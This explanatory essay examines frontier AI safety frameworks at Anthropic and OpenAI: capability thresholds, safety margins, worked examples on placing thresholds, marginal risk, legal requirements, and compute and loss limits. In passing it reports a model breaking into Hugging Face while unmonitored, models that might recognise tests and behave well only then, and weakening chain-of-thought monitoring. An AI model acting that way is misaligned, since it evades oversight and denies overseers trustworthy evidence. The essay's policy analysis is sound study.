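A safety margin is supposed to absorb such errors, along with any progress made between tests. Anthropic's first policy called for a sixfold margin in training scale, so that the tests would give warning well before a model became dangerous. The 2026 policy's example puts the ordinary pace of progress at a ninefold increase each year, which would use up a sixfold margin in about ten months. If the same increase took six months, the margin would last about five.

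In 2024, Anthropic reported that its tests in one area had not been designed to establish the sixfold margin and that its methods could not predict margins with confidence. It relied on observation and rough predictions, and thought this safe enough while capabilities improved smoothly with scale. The same update lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six, partly to avoid rushed work. If progress ran at twice the ordinary pace, a model could cross the whole margin between two rounds of tests. If a dangerous ability depends on completing a long chain of steps, even smooth improvement in each step could take a model across the margin quickly.

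### Making the decision

At OpenAI, an internal group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group judges whether a model has crossed a threshold. It reviews the test results but makes what the framework calls a "holistic judgment" rather than relying on a score alone, and it can ask for more research instead of reaching a conclusion. The group then recommends safeguards, but OpenAI's leadership can reject its advice. A committee of the board oversees these decisions.

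A model at the High level needs adequate safeguards before release. At the Critical level, it also needs them during development, and the framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified those safeguards. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical.

Astra reached the Critical threshold while OpenAI was still updating its Preparedness Framework. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published on 28 September, describes a framework for the company's new practices as still in progress. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* gave a fuller account of its safeguards in November, but the company does not appear to have published a rewritten Preparedness Framework by early December. OpenAI can argue that it followed the rule, since it paused work that fell short of its new security requirements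 and announced stronger safeguards for Astra. But it set the standard for Critical safeguards at about the same time as it had to meet that standard, so outsiders could not check the decision against criteria fixed in advance.

The framework also lets OpenAI lower its requirements if a competitor releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase overall risk, and announce it publicly. Its safeguards must also remain stronger than the competitor's. The clause makes sense if a determined attacker could use the other model instead. But if several companies had such a clause, each could weaken its safeguards in response to the others while keeping them slightly stronger than the weakest company's.

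### When models pass every test

Rule-out tests are quick, cheap and safe, but they can reassure a developer only while models fail them.

The S-curve for a single task shows why. Suppose a rule-out test has difficulty 4 and the dangerous task has difficulty 10, with a = 1 for both.

| Capability | Success on the rule-out test | Success on the dangerous task |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 50% | 0.2% |
| 6 | 88% | 2% |
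| 8 | 98% | 12% |
| 10 | 99.8% | 50% |
| 12 | 99.97% | 88% |

A score of 50 percent is reassuring. Between capabilities of 8 and 12, where the developer most needs to tell models apart, the test is saturated. Its score rises by less than two points over that range, while success on the dangerous task rises from 12 to 88 percent.

The same problem limits how much a developer can learn from a test. Suppose its experts think there is a 20 percent chance that a new model is dangerous, and that a dangerous model would pass the test 99 percent of the time. If harmless models pass 30 percent of the time, a failure lowers the estimate to about 0.4 percent. If harmless models pass 95 percent of the time, a pass raises the estimate only from 20 to 21 percent.

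OpenAI acknowledges that passing some of its evaluations "does not establish that the threshold has actually been reached". Harder tests would help, but tests that more closely resemble the dangerous task cost more, take longer and are more dangerous to run.

### Safeguards as a precaution

Anthropic ran into this problem with biology in May 2025, when it switched on its Level 3 safeguards without having established that any model needed them. Under plans it had described the previous October, smaller AI models called classifiers would read users' requests and the main model's answers as they appeared and block dangerous ones. Slower monitoring would look for anything the classifiers had missed, and staff would respond quickly when someone found a new way around them. Anthropic also planned tighter security to stop people from stealing the model's weights.

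Anthropic counts this as a success of its policy. The requirement pushed it to build better classifiers, the costs were reasonable, and some other companies introduced similar protections against biological weapons.

Anthropic had hoped that a model crossing a threshold would clearly signal to governments and other companies that they should act too. In February 2026, it wrote that its models had instead entered a "zone of ambiguity" between low and high risk. This ambiguity was enough reason for Anthropic to protect its own models as a precaution, but it was a weak case for asking everyone else to do the same.

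As in biology, it became harder to rule out that models had crossed the threshold for AI research, which the policy then in force called AI R&D-4. Anthropic concluded in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but wrote that confidently ruling out the threshold was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgement than it would like. It had already promised to write a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, whether or not the model crossed the threshold.

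OpenAI reports that it has followed a similar rule, treating models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence that they had.

Erring on the side of caution works as long as the safeguards are practical. If a developer wrongly assumes that a model needs Level 3 protection, it pays for some unnecessary classifiers and inconveniences some biologists. Higher levels could require much more. Anthropic cites a report by the research organisation RAND, which judged that the security needed to stop the most capable states from stealing a model's weights is "currently not possible" and would probably require government help. A developer that had to provide this security as soon as it could no longer rule out danger would have to stop, possibly for years, because of a test result that might not indicate any real danger.

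### From fixed levels to arguments

Anthropic said it rewrote its policy in February 2026 because the ambiguity had weakened the public case for strong measures, the political climate had turned against regulation, and the company could not meet some of the higher requirements alone. It could have defined Levels 4 and 5 loosely enough to comply easily, but thought this would go against the policy's purpose. Instead, it turned its most demanding measures into recommendations for the whole industry and adopted a less ambitious set for itself.

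The new policy relies much more on written arguments. Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report that explains how its models could cause harm, what protects against this and how much risk remains. The reports resemble safety cases, which other safety-critical industries have long used. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as an organised argument, able to withstand challenge, that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

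A developer uses a capability threshold to decide whether a model is dangerous enough to need more protection. In a safety case, the developer has to show that the model's risk is acceptable with its safeguards in place. The developer can therefore make the case without knowing exactly how capable the model is, provided the safeguards would hold even if it were more capable than it appeared in tests.

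In its August 2026 report, Anthropic makes such an argument about models that might act against their developer's wishes. Its eight main claims include that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and that safeguards would probably stop much of the harm from known problems. The claim that a severe, unknown and pervasive flaw is "very unlikely" rests on four supporting claims, which draw on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately harmful training, the training methods used and direct tests of the models' behaviour.

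That argument is weaker if all four kinds of evidence could be wrong for the same reason. Suppose each would miss a serious flaw one time in five. All four would miss it only once in 625 times if their errors were independent, but one time in five if they always failed together, which is as often as any one of them alone. A model that could recognise tests and behave well during them might cause such a shared failure. Anthropic lists this among the report's limitations, along with the possibility that capabilities change suddenly with scale.

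Outside review should help find such weaknesses, but the policy requires it only in some cases. An April 2026 update lets Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the company's board, request a review and approve the reviewers.

OpenAI is moving in the same direction and wants to make its safety arguments earlier. In its September guidelines, it called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It described full safety cases as an aspiration, because each new level of capability makes an AI model's behaviour harder to predict than that of an aircraft or a reactor.

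OpenAI also reduced its reliance on estimating a model's capability correctly. Monitoring was not running on the model that broke into Hugging Face because OpenAI had underestimated what it could do, according to Constantin, who cites the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. OpenAI now monitors all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. If the system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. This trigger responds to what a model does, so it can work even when the developer has misjudged the model's capability. It does not help against harm that takes less than 30 minutes or behaviour the monitor misses.

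### The promise to pause

Critics see the 2026 version as a retreat from Anthropic's original commitment to pause, which GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes as covering both development and deployment. In April, Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit, even if the policy did not require it. But any company can do that, and the original promise was valuable because it would bind Anthropic when pausing was expensive and its competitors were catching up. Anthropic loosened the promise before reaching the levels at which keeping it would have cost the most.

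There were earlier signs of the same tendency. In May 2025, the month it activated Level 3, Anthropic narrowed the security standard for that level. The old version had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. The new one excluded all sophisticated insiders, as well as any insider compromised by a state. Anthropic called the revision minor, but it reduced the kinds of thief the company had to defend against.

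Anthropic replies that a promise nobody can keep provides little safety. Some of the higher safeguards might be impossible without collective action, and Anthropic thought it more honest to admit this in advance than to weaken the levels later. A pause by one developer would also do little to reduce the danger if less careful rivals carried on. The old commitment was less firm than it looked, because Anthropic had left the later levels largely undefined and could not be certain when a model had reached a threshold.

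These are good reasons to change the thresholds, but weaker reasons to give up a binding consequence, because Anthropic could have promised to pause under conditions that were easier to check, such as missing a deadline for a particular safeguard. The new policy's non-binding goals put some pressure on the company. One goal was to find ways around its biological weapons filters at least as well as all the participants in its public reward programme combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that it met this goal in October 2026, almost three months early, after comparing its automated system with the programme's results. The test was fairly demanding, but Anthropic chose the goal, ran the comparison and decided that it had succeeded.

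### How the frameworks compare

The most detailed outside assessment predates Anthropic's rewrite. In December 2025, the nonprofit SaferAI scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave Anthropic the highest score, 34 percent, and Cohere the lowest, 8 percent, with a median of 18 percent. A company that adopted the industry's best practice on every criterion would have scored 54 percent, so most could have improved a great deal by copying one another.

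Copying would help least with thresholds. Even this imaginary best company would have scored only 39 percent on risk analysis and evaluation, which covers thresholds, compared with 75 percent on governance. All twelve companies scored below 25 percent on stating how much risk they would accept, often because they used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. Outsiders can't tell whether a threshold is in the right place without a stated limit on acceptable risk.

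SaferAI also found that companies left themselves a lot of discretion. Many wrote that they "may consider" important steps such as pausing, and often did not make clear who had the final say. Some measured risk relative to competitors, as OpenAI's clause on marginal risk does. Several commitments had weakened over time without a clear explanation. Anthropic's 2026 rewrite does better on that last point because the company published its reasons and a record of the changes.

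The scores measure what companies have written down, so a company could do better or worse in practice than its score suggests. SaferAI based its criteria on a risk management framework it had helped develop, and people with other priorities might weight the criteria differently. But the mismatched cyber thresholds that Anterola and colleagues found point to the same problem.

### Legal requirements

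Laws in Europe and the United States now require large developers to have frameworks but let them choose most of the thresholds. Under the European Union's AI Act, a company can sign a code of practice to show that it is complying. Signatories must give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets specified standards for managing risk. To follow the code, OpenAI defines tiers of capability for its main risks and records why it considers the remaining risk acceptable and when that reasoning might no longer hold.

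California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework that also covers models they use only internally. A company that violates its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, although SaferAI notes that the law doesn't make clear what counts as a violation. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026), developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. Fines for a first violation can be up to $1 million.

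Penalties in the EU can be much larger. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (The Next Web, August 2026) reports a maximum fine of 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with €10 billion in turnover, the maximum would be €300 million.

Enforcing companies' own frameworks makes their promises more credible, but it also gives companies a reason to keep those promises vague. A regulator can easily show that a company missed a test it had promised to run every six months, but would struggle to prove that a model could "significantly help" a novice when the company itself can't tell.

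## Where to draw the line if risk jumps, climbs or levels off

Precise wording makes a threshold easier to enforce, but the threshold can still be in the wrong place. Where it should be depends on how harm grows with capability and how well the developer can measure both.

An invented example shows how much this matters. A developer gives each model a score for one kind of dangerous capability. Safeguards cost 1 unit per model, counting staff, computing power and the legitimate users they turn away, and they remove 80 percent of the harm the developer expects. If H is the expected harm without safeguards, in the same units, they are worth having when

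0.8 × H > 1, which means H > 1.25

The tests' errors have a standard deviation of 3 points, so the measured score is within 3 points of the true one about two-thirds of the time.

### If harm jumps

Suppose there is a step in risk, with H at 0.1 below a certain score and 10 above it. The developer's best guess is that the jump comes at 50, with a standard deviation of 5. If q is the chance that a model has passed the jump, then

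H = 0.1 + 9.9 × q

This exceeds 1.25 once q is above 1.15 / 9.9, or 11.6 percent. Safeguards therefore become worth using while the model is still probably harmless.

To turn that chance into a score, the developer combines its uncertainty about the jump with the error in its tests, which gives a standard deviation of √(5² + 3²), or about 5.8. In a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, a value falls more than 1.19 standard deviations below the average 11.6 percent of the time. The line belongs at

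50 − 1.19 × 5.8 ≈ 43

Most of this 7-point margin comes from not knowing where the jump is, since perfect tests would move the line only to 44. A worse disaster would widen the margin. If harm after the jump were 100 instead of 10, safeguards would be worthwhile once the chance of having passed the jump exceeded about 1.2 percent, which happens at a score near 37.

### If harm climbs

Now suppose that harm grows exponentially with the true score c, from 0.1 at a score of 30 to 10 at a score of 70. It multiplies by ten every 20 points:

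H = 0.1 × 10^((c − 30)/20)

H reaches 1.25 at a score of about 52. Because the curve bends upwards, a score that is 3 points too low understates harm by more than a score 3 points too high overstates it. On average, test error therefore adds 6 percent to expected harm, which lowers the line by half a point. If the developer were also as unsure about the position of the whole curve as about the jump, the line would drop to 50.

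| Measured score | Chance of having passed the jump | Expected harm if it jumps | Expected harm if it climbs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | 0.5% | 0.15 | 0.19 |
| 40 | 4% | 0.53 | 0.34 |
| 43 | 12% | 1.2 | 0.47 |
| 47 | 30% | 3.1 | 0.75 |
| 50 | 50% | 5.1 | 1.1 |
| 52 | 63% | 6.4 | 1.3 |
| 60 | 96% | 9.6 | 3.4 |

When risk climbs, a small mistake in placing the line does little harm. If the line is one point too high, the most affected model goes without safeguards that would have saved 1.12 units at a cost of 1, a net loss of 0.12. If risk instead jumps at exactly 50 and safeguards begin at 51, a model in between causes 10 units of harm. Safeguards would have reduced the total to 3 (2 units of remaining harm plus their cost), so the loss is 7 units, nearly sixty times as much. The losses differ because the saving on the climb equals the cost at the correct line and the gap between them grows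 slowly from there, while the saving at the jump rises at once from 0.08 units to 8.

When the developer doesn't know where the jump is, setting the line too low is safer than setting it too high. A line five points too high causes a loss of up to 2 units per model, compared with up to 0.8 for a line five points too low.

Underestimating harm matters more when risk climbs than when it jumps. If the developer has underestimated harm by half at every score on the climb, its line should be 6 points lower. If it has underestimated the harm after the jump by half, the line should move only about 2 points. So research into how much damage an attack would do is especially valuable for a climb, and research into what finally makes the attack possible is especially valuable for a jump.

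### One line or several

Suppose the developer can add a second layer of safeguards, which costs another unit and removes 80 percent of the harm that the first layer lets through. The second layer is worth adding when 0.8 × 0.2 × H exceeds 1, which means H is above 6.25. A third layer on the same terms is worth adding when H is above 31.25. If risk climbs, the three layers become worth adding at scores of about 52, 66 and 80.

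The case for several tiers is that a single tier would introduce some layers too early or others too late. If the developer adopted all three layers at 52, it would spend 3 units to prevent about 1.2 units of harm. If it waited until 80 to adopt them all, it would have left up to 31 units of harm unprevented. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) recommends a tiered system, with categories based on expected harm and responses that developers specify in advance.

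Intermediate tiers make less sense if harm jumps. The first two layers are only worth using after the jump, so a developer that knew where it was would switch them on together. A developer that was unsure would switch on the first at a score of about 43 and the second at about 52, but would still need the second ready early, in case a new finding showed that a model had already passed the jump.

Near a possible jump, the developer should also stop raising capability until the safeguards work, whereas on a climb a deadline for finishing them might be enough. If risk jumps and the developer goes from 43 to 50 before safeguards are ready, expected harm quadruples. If risk climbs, the same 7-point gain from 52 to 59 slightly more than doubles it. A climb may also give warning through a growing number of small incidents, while a jump may give none.

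Infrequent tests are especially risky near a jump. If a model scores 40 on one test and 50 on the next, the chance that it has passed the jump rises from 4 to 50 percent between them. An older forum post, *a brief assessment of openai's preparedness framework*, makes this point with in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt. That ability emerged fully over a fivefold increase in computing power, so the post argues that a dangerous change could take a threefold increase or less.

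### If harm levels off

Suppose harm follows the same climb up to a score of 60 and then stays at about 3.2 units because of a bottleneck. The first layer of safeguards is still worth adding from a score of 52, but the second never is, because that requires harm above 6.25 units. A model that scores 90 therefore needs no stronger safeguards against this harm than one that scores 60.

The developer still needs the first layer, which keeps expected harm at about 0.6 units per model. Removing it because the risk had stopped growing would multiply the harm by five. The developer also has to watch for the bottleneck easing, for example if skilled laboratory work became cheap to automate. The plateau applies to only one danger, and the same gain from 60 to 90 might take the model past a jump in another.

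Developers often won't know whether risk will jump, climb or level off. If the developer in the example thinks a jump and a climb are equally likely, it should draw its first line at about 45, much closer to the line for a jump than to the line for a climb, because the possibility of a sudden large harm outweighs the savings from waiting. The developer can then add further tiers above that line and move them as it learns more.

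### Small increases that add up

All these calculations use the total harm a model could do. Many developers instead look at marginal risk, the risk a model adds over a baseline. If the baseline is the previous release, the comparison can miss gradual increases that a fixed baseline, such as OpenAI's for biology, would show.

Suppose each release adds 10 percent to the risk of the one before. After 24 releases, the risk is 1.1²⁴, or 9.8 times what it was at the start. If the starting level was 0.5 units, the tenth release takes the total past 1.25, the level at which safeguards become worthwhile. But even the 24th release adds only about 0.45 units. A developer that compared each increase with the cost of safeguards would still have adopted none by then, although the total would be 4.9 units.

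*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns of this exponential growth, especially for models with downloadable weights. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* finds that developers are inconsistent about whether they compare a model with a world without modern AI or with the riskiest models already available.

There is still a good reason to use marginal risk. Safeguards on a new model can't prevent an attack that someone could carry out just as easily with an old one, so if older models are freely available, the new safeguards can prevent only the added risk. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) argues on these grounds that an open model adds minimal risk if it only reproduces capabilities that are already cheap and accessible. If developers ignored what older models already make possible,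 they would spend money and turn away legitimate users for no gain in safety.

When AI worsens an existing danger, Koessler and colleagues also prefer to measure the increase in risk. They say developers should state it in absolute terms, because a 5 percent rise in deaths from heart attacks means far more deaths than a 5 percent rise in deaths from shark attacks.

The defence works only if the old model remains available and unprotected. A developer that serves its models from its own computers can add safeguards to all of them at once, so it can prevent the accumulated harm as well as the latest increase. Nobody can do that for weights that people have already downloaded, so releases of downloadable weights should be judged before they happen, with later releases in mind.

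Competitors' models are a weaker baseline. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with safety frameworks referred in some way to risk relative to competitors. They think marginal risk is sensible in general but object to a company lowering its safeguards because a rival's are weak. Doing so would leave the risk of misuse unchanged only if attackers knew about the rival's model, could easily switch to it, and gained nothing from using both. Even then, harm from bad medical advice would rise because more people would be using a poorly protected model.

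Williams and colleagues doubt that an airline could persuade a regulator to let it relax its safety measures by pointing out that a competitor had killed more passengers. But a relative standard can also improve safety. They describe a principle in European transport under which a new system must be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art, so risk per system can't grow.

*marginal risk is bs*, a forum post, gives the example of a laboratory so careless that it has a 1 percent chance each month of starting a pandemic, or 11 percent over a year. A second, identical laboratory would raise the yearly chance to 21 percent, so a correct calculation of marginal risk wouldn't excuse it. The discussion under the post covers a harder case, in which three developers each carry an independent 80 percent risk of causing a disaster. The chance that at least one does is 99.2 percent, and removing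 any one developer lowers it only to 96 percent. Each can truthfully say that it adds only about 3 points and use that as an excuse, and the added risk shrinks further as the other developers become more dangerous.

A fixed baseline avoids this, but Frontier Model Forum's *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks* notes that it could put a careful developer at a disadvantage if others carried on with weaker safeguards, while a moving baseline can lead to "risk creep". Developers could keep the advantages of both by using marginal risk to decide which safeguards will help and a fixed limit on total risk to decide when something has to change. If the limit were three times the starting risk, the twelfth release in the 10 percent example would exceed it. *CENTRY* (2026) proposes something similar, with a risk budget for each component of an AI system and continual estimates of how much of that budget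 the system is using.

### Setting the acceptable risk directly

Suppose regulators in the worked example set a risk threshold of at most 1 unit of expected harm per model. If harm climbs with capability, a model can reach a score of 50 without safeguards, 64 with one layer and 78 with two. If harm jumps, one layer is enough only up to about 50. Past that point, one layer would leave 2 units of harm, so the developer has to stop there until the second layer works, regardless of the cost. The same risk threshold can therefore produce several tiers for one danger and a firm stop for another.

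Koessler and colleagues argue that risk thresholds allow different dangers to be held to the same standard, since a death from a cyberattack counts as much as a death from a virus. Setting the limit in advance also makes it harder for a company to look at its results and decide that they are acceptable. But the company then has a reason to produce low risk estimates, so Koessler and colleagues suggest giving separate parts of the problem to separate assessors. One might estimate how much a model helps someone acquire a biological agent and another how much it helps them release the agent, so that neither assessor controls the final figure.

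The limit also has to cover a clearly defined set of harms. US regulators used to allow a risk of 30 in a million for each of three dangers from rocket launches, then replaced these with a combined limit of 100 in a million, which is about the same overall. A company that split biological risk into ten scenarios and allowed 1 unit for each would accept up to 10 units in total.

Other industries give little guidance on what level of risk to accept. In one survey that Koessler and colleagues cite, the acceptable yearly probability of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranged from one in a million for transporting dangerous goods in Britain to one in 100 billion for certain installations in Switzerland. Some regulators are stricter about larger disasters. The Dutch probability limit for nuclear accidents is a hundred times lower when the number of deaths is ten times higher. A similar rule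 for AI would widen the safety margin before a jump in risk.

In *Responsible Scaling*, Anderson-Samways, Ee and colleagues (2024) compared Anthropic's first policy with risk limits used elsewhere. Anthropic had tentatively set one Level 4 threshold at the point where the risk of misuse from AI equalled the risk without AI. Research they cite puts the risk of a biological catastrophe at about 1 in 100 per year. The loosest limit they found for an event with at least 1,000 deaths was 1 in 10,000, so Anthropic's threshold would have allowed a hundred times as much risk. They also objected that the baseline was so uncertain that a company could choose a convenient estimate.

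### Modelling the path to harm

Setting a risk threshold requires an estimate of risk, which a test score alone doesn't provide. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes risk modelling as tracing the paths from a hazard to a harm and estimating how likely and severe each path is. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes doing this with Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of uncertain quantities in which each link shows how one quantity changes the probability of another.

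A very small one might have three quantities: whether a model has expert hacking skill, whether the target patches its software promptly, and whether an attack succeeds. Suppose the chances of success are these:

| | Prompt patching | Slow patching |
|---|---|---|
| Model without expert skill | 2% | 10% |
| Model with expert skill | 10% | 50% |

If there is a 30 percent chance that the model has expert skill, and 40 percent of targets patch slowly, an attack has an 11 percent chance of success. If the model then passes a test that expert models pass 80 percent of the time and others 20 percent of the time, the chance that it has expert skill rises to 63 percent, and the chance of a successful attack rises to 18 percent. If better patching habits later cut the share of slow patchers to 10 percent, the chance of a successful attack falls to 10 percent, slightly below where it started, although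 the evidence of the model's skill hasn't changed.

A capability threshold would have been based only on the test result. Jackson and colleagues criticise current frameworks for treating a model as risky above a cut-off and safe below it, because this hides both the uncertainty and the influence of everything outside the model. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) applies Bayesian networks to scenarios such as a ransomware attack on a small business. It estimates the risk if attackers make no significant use of AI and the risk if they all use it fully. The difference is a marginal risk that doesn't shrink as rival models improve.

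*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) takes its figures from the frequency of similar past events, incident reports and experts. This suits phishing and ransomware, where there are many past cases and new ones keep occurring. For a pandemic that nobody has yet caused, nearly every figure would be a judgement. A Bayesian network can include a possible jump in risk, but the evidence about where the jump lies would still be missing.

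### Arguing that a model is safe enough

Very strong safeguards would make the position of the jump matter less. In the example, safeguards that removed 99 percent of harm would leave 0.1 units after the jump, the same as an unprotected model causes before it. The developer could defend a release in a safety case without knowing which side of the jump the model was on. But it would have to show that the safeguards were that effective, which may be just as hard.

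*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) takes "safe enough" to mean that the risk is not unacceptable, so a safety case still needs a limit on acceptable risk. Without one, the company that writes the safety case also decides how strong it has to be.

OpenAI's September guidelines for safety cases in training are meant to ensure that each case faces some opposition. According to 卜's Chinese news report, *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, another employee must write a dissenting report that looks for weaknesses in the argument, and the training team must answer it. Each senior reviewer can veto the training run. If someone discovers a problem that could invalidate the safety case, such as a new security flaw, the company must start a plan to pause every affected training run. These rules make a weak argument harder to approve, although everyone involved works for the company that wants to train the model.

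### Bright lines and graded rules

Graded rules give a developer more to argue about. Suppose safeguards become compulsory when the chance of a successful attack reaches 10 percent. The first estimate in the Bayesian example was 11 percent, but a developer that assumed 30 percent of targets patch slowly, instead of 40 percent, would get just under 10 percent and could carry on without them. Both assumptions might be reasonable, and an outsider would struggle to show that the developer chose the lower figure because it was convenient. With a bright line, an outsider needs to check only whether a model scored above 43 and whether the developer stopped.

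This argument is strongest where risk jumps, because bending the rule does more damage there. A developer that bends it by adjusting a score 3 points can lose about 1 unit per model near a jump and 0.4 on a climb, and it may do the same with the next model.

But companies have more reason to game a single threshold than a series of tiers. If every safeguard becomes compulsory at one score, a company saves a great deal by scoring just below it, whereas tiers spread the cost. Precise wording doesn't help much if the tests are ambiguous, as Anthropic found with its fixed levels. Companies can also remove a numerical threshold. Jackson and colleagues note that OpenAI's 2023 framework proposed treating a model as high-risk if it more than doubled people's productivity on key cyber tasks. OpenAI later dropped the figure, and the researchers don't know why.

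Graded rules can also use bright lines. If risk climbs, a policy could set thresholds in advance at scores of 52, 66 and 80, name the tests, and state which safeguards each score requires. The company would have no more discretion than under a single threshold. Setting the lines would take judgement, but regulators or outside experts could do that before anyone knew how the next model would score.

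Radiation regulators generally assume that no dose is completely safe and that cancer risk rises in proportion to dose, which leaves no natural place to draw a line. They set legal dose limits anyway, and they also expect employers to keep exposure below those limits as low as reasonably achievable. Koessler and colleagues describe a closely related British principle, under which a company must keep reducing a risk until the cost of going further is "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit. Critics call the principle vague and say it encourages excessive caution, but the legal dose limits still apply when people disagree about what is reasonable.

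AI developers could copy this arrangement, with a firm limit well before any suspected jump in risk and a duty to keep improving safeguards while their models are still under that limit. This would be harder to enforce than radiation limits, because a dosimeter measures a worker's exposure directly, while AI developers design and run many of the tests used to decide whether their own models have reached a limit.

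## Limits on overall capability and on the pace of progress

Thresholds for cyberattacks or biological weapons protect only against dangers that somebody anticipated, and the tests won't reveal a danger that nobody did. Since September 2026, leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic have therefore proposed more general limits, some on how capable models may become and others on how fast they improve.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, describes large training runs as experiments that sometimes surprise the people who run them. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), he says an AI can become very dangerous by surpassing people at enough things, even if it doesn't match them at everything. He also says it is getting harder to tell how capable a model is.

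### Training compute

Lawmakers already use one general measure, the number of operations that go into training. The European Union's line is 10²⁵ operations, and US rules such as California's SB 53 use 10²⁶. A developer can estimate the number before it starts, because pretraining a language model takes roughly

6 × N × D

operations, where N is the number of parameters the model uses for each token and D is the number of tokens in the training text. With 200 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens, the total is 1.2 × 10²⁵, just over the European line.

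These compute thresholds have become less useful because developers keep finding ways to get more capability out of each operation. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, reports in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier. A rule that covered only models above 10²⁶ would have missed them. Kaplan adds that public estimates of the company's training compute have usually been too high, so outsiders couldn't reliably tell which models were over the threshold. He still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

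Results from Magic, a small company, suggest how much more efficient pretraining can become. *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) reports that Magic matched the base model of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading Chinese open-weight model, with about a fiftieth of the operations, for around $0.5 million. A base model has finished pretraining but had no later training. After a run ten times larger, Magic's model predicted text better than any public base model it was compared with. These are the company's own measurements, and they cover only text prediction. The saving in operations ranged from about 45-fold on research papers to 127-fold on mathematical reasoning.

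If a model that once took 10²⁵ operations to train now takes 2 × 10²³, regulators could lower the compute threshold to match. But the lower threshold would also cover many weaker models whose developers used older methods.

### How a limit on loss would work

Pretraining loss avoids this problem because a better training method lowers the loss even if the developer uses no more compute. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains how to calculate it. The tester runs the model on some text, records the probability it gives to each actual next token, and averages the negative natural logarithms of those probabilities. If a model gives one token a probability of 90 percent and the next 10 percent, the values are 0.11 and 2.30, and the loss is about 1.2.

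This average is also called log-perplexity. Raising e to the power of this average gives the perplexity, which is the number of equally likely options that would leave the model just as uncertain. Overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives the figures below, except for the perplexities, which are calculated from those figures.

| OpenAI's models | Log-perplexity | Perplexity |
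|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.7 |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.5 |
| First groundbreaking results in mathematics | about 0.76 | 2.1 |
| Further transformative abilities expected | 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 |

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that developers mostly harness an intelligence that comes from training a model to predict a very large body of text. Predicting text and compressing it are equivalent, since a good predictor can store likely tokens in very few bits. An ideal compressor would need about 1.4 bits per token at GPT-3.5's loss and about 1.0 at a loss of 0.70. On this view, loss is a good measure of general capability because nobody has to decide in advance which skills matter.

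Pachocki expects new abilities to appear between 0.68 and 0.70 but writes "I don't know what those capabilities will be". He proposes that developers agree on common limits, based on loss and other measurements. Developers would not cross the first limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone, and would then set the next limit.

His example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which people or other models read the reasoning a model writes. OpenAI relies heavily on this method, but Pachocki says it is becoming less dependable. One cause is that better pretraining lets models do more without writing any reasoning, which leaves less for a monitor to read. This is a strong argument for limiting loss in particular.

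### Sudden abilities on a smooth curve

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, for METR, 2026) fits two straight lines to OpenAI's loss figures for its models since GPT-3.5. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, or 7.1 times as fast. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take OpenAI under five months at the new rate, compared with 2.7 years at the old one.

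The two lines don't show how unevenly loss fell. It dropped by about 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which would have taken more than three years at the old rate, and then hardly changed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-5.2 had almost the same loss as GPT-4 had nearly three years earlier.

The sharp fall in 2026 could therefore be OpenAI catching up. gw (2026) suggests in *gw's Shortform* that the company struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, fixed the problem around March 2026, and then applied two years of ordinary human research all at once. Averaged over the whole period since GPT-4, the fall to 0.76 is about 0.04 a year, much slower than the fall in 2026. If gw is right, the fall should slow again once OpenAI has caught up, whereas it should stay fast if AI is speeding up the research. A few months of data aren't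 enough to tell which explanation is right.

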